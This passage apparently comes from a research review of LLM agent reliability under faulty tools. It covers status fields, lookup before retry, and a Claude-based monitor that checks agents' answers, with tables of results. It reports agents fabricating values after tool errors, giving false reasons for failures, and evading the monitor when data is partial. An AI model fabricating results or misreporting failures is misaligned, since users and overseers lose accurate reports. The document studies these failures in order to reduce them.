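The researchers labelled only false results, so the harm from a wrong label is unknown. If a provider marks a correct result as unreliable, an agent that obeys the label will reject it.

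For missing values, the existing status field may be a better place for a warning. Sethi and colleagues propose that the program around a tool report failures that the tool itself doesn't signal. In the shop example, the program could check whether the quantity is a number and return "error" if it isn't. Their results suggest that this would prevent most fabricated balances and stock counts, but they haven't tested it. The check wouldn't catch a wrong quantity that is still a valid number, such as an incorrect 140.

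### Checking before repeating an action

Agents that change data face a different problem. If a request to send a customer a welcome message times out, the message may or may not have gone out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a program around the tool that handles such cases as follows:

1. Send the request with an identifying key, so that a server that supports such keys can recognise a repeat and carry it out only once.
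2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, pass it on to the agent.
3. If the response is unclear, wait briefly and look up whether the intended change has happened.
4. If it has, report success. If the lookup is inconclusive, wait and look again.
5. If the change has not happened, send the request again with the same key.

The lookup has to cover the whole intended change. An invoice record may exist but lack the amount, so finding a record isn't enough.

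In a simulator, agents built on Gemini Flash-Lite carried out two tasks, 25 times for each setting. At the highest fault level, a request had a 35% chance of timing out after the tool had received it. On the customer task, agents that retried blindly created duplicates, such as repeated messages, in 72% of runs and completed 64% of runs correctly. With the lookup, agents created duplicates in 20% of runs and completed all runs correctly. On the invoice task, the lookup reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 76% to 20%.

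In a separate comparison on the customer task, looking up the state improved results, but retrying added no benefit. Blind retries led to about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Looking up the state and never retrying led to 80% success and 20% duplicates, while looking it up before a retry led to 72% success and 28% duplicates.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it might in practice, because the prompt for the blind agents told them to retry without checking. The researchers also had to write each lookup by hand for its task. The procedure adds no lookups when the tool's response is clear, so it shouldn't cause over-checking with a sound tool. But this means it also accepts a false "ok", such as an update in the shop that returned "ok" without saving the 200.

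### A monitor for the agent's answer

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor their agents. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews the run after every step. If the agent keeps repeating a hopeless call, drifts from the task or gives up too soon, the monitor can insert advice into the agent's next turn, up to five times per run.

It then checks the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

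1. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent received and rejects the answer if the two differ.
2. For other values, the code searches the tool results and rejects the answer if none of its main values appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. In the remaining cases, the language model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

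Each rejection comes with advice, and the agent may revise its answer once. The researchers chose this design after an earlier monitor that only asked a language model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of that monitor's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

Across the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the monitor improved both measures:

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
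|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Without the check for a different question | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

Fabrication fell for all four agents, but the weaker ones benefited most. Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers rose from 19% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 33% to 55%. Some of this gain probably came from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checking, in which case a developer might do better to use the stronger model as the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The recalculation step sometimes misinterpreted the task and rejected correct totals.

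The monitor was least effective when agents received partial data, which was also when they fabricated most. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, no error appeared and the monitor never acted. Recalculating wouldn't have exposed the $32,000 revenue figure either, since it matched the rows the agent had received. To catch it, the monitor would need information from outside those rows, such as the full table's row count.

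Monitoring also costs money. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults but report no results for those runs, so it is unknown how many sound answers the monitor would reject or delay.

### Which remedy for which failure

The table matches each failure with the remedy that has the best evidence here, and separates the effects with faulty and sound tools.

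| Failure | Remedy | With faulty tools | With sound tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false result | "Verify" prompt | Adoption 4 to 10 points lower | Accuracy about the same, extra calls not reported |
| Answering without a usable value | Status line | Dishonest answers down from 14.1% to 0.9% | Not tested |
| Stating a wrong value after an error | Monitor | Fabrication down from 17.3% to 10.8% | Not reported |
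| Repeating an action that worked | Lookup before a retry | Duplicates down from 72% to 20% in one task | Not tested, but no lookups after a clear response |
| Making redundant calls | CARE-PO | Not tested | 8% to 59% fewer calls on GAIA, accuracy kept |

The table has no tested remedy for agents rejecting sound results or inventing explanations. None of these experiments was designed to stop agents from rejecting sound results, and the "compare" prompt could make that problem worse. Giving the model the current date and its training cutoff is a sensible precaution against disbelief in recent news, but no one has measured its effect. The status line makes the model admit that a lookup failed, but the model can still give a false reason for the failure.

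The largest gap in the evidence is over-checking. The results for the "verify" prompt, the status line, the reliability labels and the monitor don't show how many unnecessary calls they cause when an agent's tools work. They may cause some, because prompts that demand certainty made programming agents repeat tests without succeeding more often. The "verify" prompt is more restrained, because it asks for a single, different check and only after a conflict.

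How often a tool's result conflicts with the model's memory depends on what that memory covers and how current it is. A shop's agent has no memory of the stock, so a plain count of 140 will rarely trigger a check, even when it is wrong. If an agent answers questions about the news and its training data is two years old, many correct results may conflict with that data and lead the agent to search again each time.
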